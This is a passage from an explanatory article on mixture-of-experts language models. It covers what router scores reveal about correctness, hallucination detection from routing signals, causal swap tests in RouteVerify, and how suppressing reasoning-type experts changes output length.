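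To see whether a router could do better without hindsight, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. On tokens that were hard for the model, they sampled alternative routes and trained the router toward the one with the lowest loss. They tested the result on 90 competition problems outside the training data, with 160 attempts at each. The chance of at least one correct answer in K attempts rose slightly for most values of K, in both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b.

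Unlike the comparison of 33 routes, this result shows that a router can realize some of the unused potential, though probably only a small part, because the retrained router had to choose before seeing the next token. On the original solutions, it picked the best route for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6% but still below chance, and the average probability of the written token in that group fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. Yoon and colleagues also don't compare their method with training the same router on the ordinary loss, so some of the gain may come from extra training on math.

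*Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026) argues that routers learn to favor frequent patterns and can fail to select the experts that a rare fact depends on. It proposes choosing experts by their measured causal effect instead of their router scores. If the argument is right, a routing record is least informative about correctness when an answer depends on rare facts, and those are the answers users most need to check.

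### Predicting errors from routing

Routing can be useful without explaining anything. A program might detect a model's errors from its routing even if the routing didn't cause them, just as a barometer predicts storms even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather.

Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, built such a program to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements. For each token, its inputs include how evenly the router spreads its probabilities, how similar the selected experts' outputs are, and how often each expert has run so far. It also uses measures of the hidden states and attention weights. They trained it on answers to news questions from 2024 and 2025, then tested it on news questions from the first half of 2026 and on four other sets of questions.

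The score is the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct case. Guessing scores 0.5. The table averages scores over the five test sets and uses the best version of the detector in each case.

| Model and level | New detector | Best earlier method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, whole answers | 0.912 | 0.901 |
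| OLMoE, whole answers | 0.882 | 0.866 |
| Gemma 4, single tokens | 0.753 | 0.551 |
| OLMoE, single tokens | 0.762 | 0.639 |

The detector was slightly better than earlier methods at judging whole answers and much better at locating the false words. But Fonseca and colleagues didn't test it with only the routing measures or only the others, so we can't tell how much the routing measures help. The most obvious one, the evenness of the router's probabilities, did badly by itself, scoring 0.565 for OLMoE's answers and 0.327 for Gemma's. Gemma's router was less certain on correct answers than on incorrect ones.

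The scores for whole answers may also be inflated. Each question appeared twice, once with a supporting text in the prompt and once without. In the training data, 85% of Gemma's answers without the text contained hallucinations, compared with 13% of its answers with it. A detector that recognized only whether the prompt included a supporting text would have an AUROC of about 0.86 on that data. Routing could easily depend on whether the prompt contains a long supporting text, even if it is unrelated to whether the answer is true.

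### A signal that the model may not use

*RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) tested prediction and causation in the same nine mixture-of-experts models. The researchers gave the models step-by-step solutions and asked whether the latest step was correct. The solutions came in 290 pairs, each with one correct step and one mistaken step.

In the eight models with recordings, a linear classifier predicted from the router scores whether a step was correct, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 on held-out problems. A classifier based on the words of the step scored 0.74, and one based on the hidden state scored 0.83 to 0.91. The router scores therefore contain information about correctness, though slightly less than the hidden state from which the router computes them.

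They then replaced the router scores on one solution with scores recorded on another and measured how the model's verdict shifted. In all nine models, doing this in every expert layer moved the verdict toward the label of the solution the scores came from, and moved it more than random changes of the same size did. The router scores may have carried the information about correctness into the verdict.

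A shift toward the other step's label doesn't show that an intervention transferred information about correctness. Suppose the verdict is a number, with positive values meaning "incorrect", and a model gives −2 to the correct step and +2 to the mistaken one. If an intervention merely makes the model worse at distinguishing the steps and halves both numbers, they become −1 and +1, so each has moved toward the other step's label.

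Du and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. They kept the solution under evaluation fixed and inserted router scores twice, once from a correct step in another problem and once from a mistaken one. Any general confusion from the swap should affect both runs about equally. If the scores carry information about correctness, those from the mistaken step should make the verdict more negative.

They did so reliably in only one of the nine models, gpt-oss-20b. With nine models and no correction for multiple tests, there is about a 20% chance of getting at least one such result by luck. With the hidden state in a single layer replaced instead, the source's correctness made a clear difference in eight of the nine models. Replacing the combined output of the experts made a difference in five.

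So the router scores indicate whether a step is correct, and changing them affects the verdict, but the model mostly doesn't seem to use them to pass on that information. This can happen because the scores reflect almost anything prominent in the hidden state, which also reaches the verdict directly. The test doesn't rule out a small effect, since the interval for Gemma 4 ran from −0.01 to 0.45.

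### When a predictive label gives the wrong forecast

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, found experts whose routing predicts what kind of reasoning a model is doing, and then suppressed them. They had a language model label each sentence of Qwen3-30B-A3B's reasoning as one of six types, including planning, carrying out a step, and reflection (checking or revising earlier work). A linear classifier using one layer's router scores for a single token predicted the type with an average F1 of 0.608 on new problems, compared with 0.096 for always guessing the most common type. Using router scores from nine layers raised the F1 to 0.659, about the same as the 0.658 from the hidden state.

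Suppressing the reflection experts lengthened the model's output by 5% on 100 math problems, even though the model had wasted much of its effort rechecking answers it had already found. Suppressing 200 planning experts shortened the output by 22%, though the model kept planning. In a related model, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng restarted the reasoning at 314 points after the first answer and looked at what the model planned next. With normal routing, it tried a new approach in 23 cases and wrapped up in 23. With the planning experts suppressed, it tried a new approach in 11 cases and wrapped up in 68.

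Across four models and four sets of problems, suppressing the selected experts always shortened the output, by a median of 30%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Suppressing the same number of random experts usually made the output longer. But an engineer relying on just the routing record and the labels would have suppressed the reflection experts first, and only the intervention showed that this was the wrong group.
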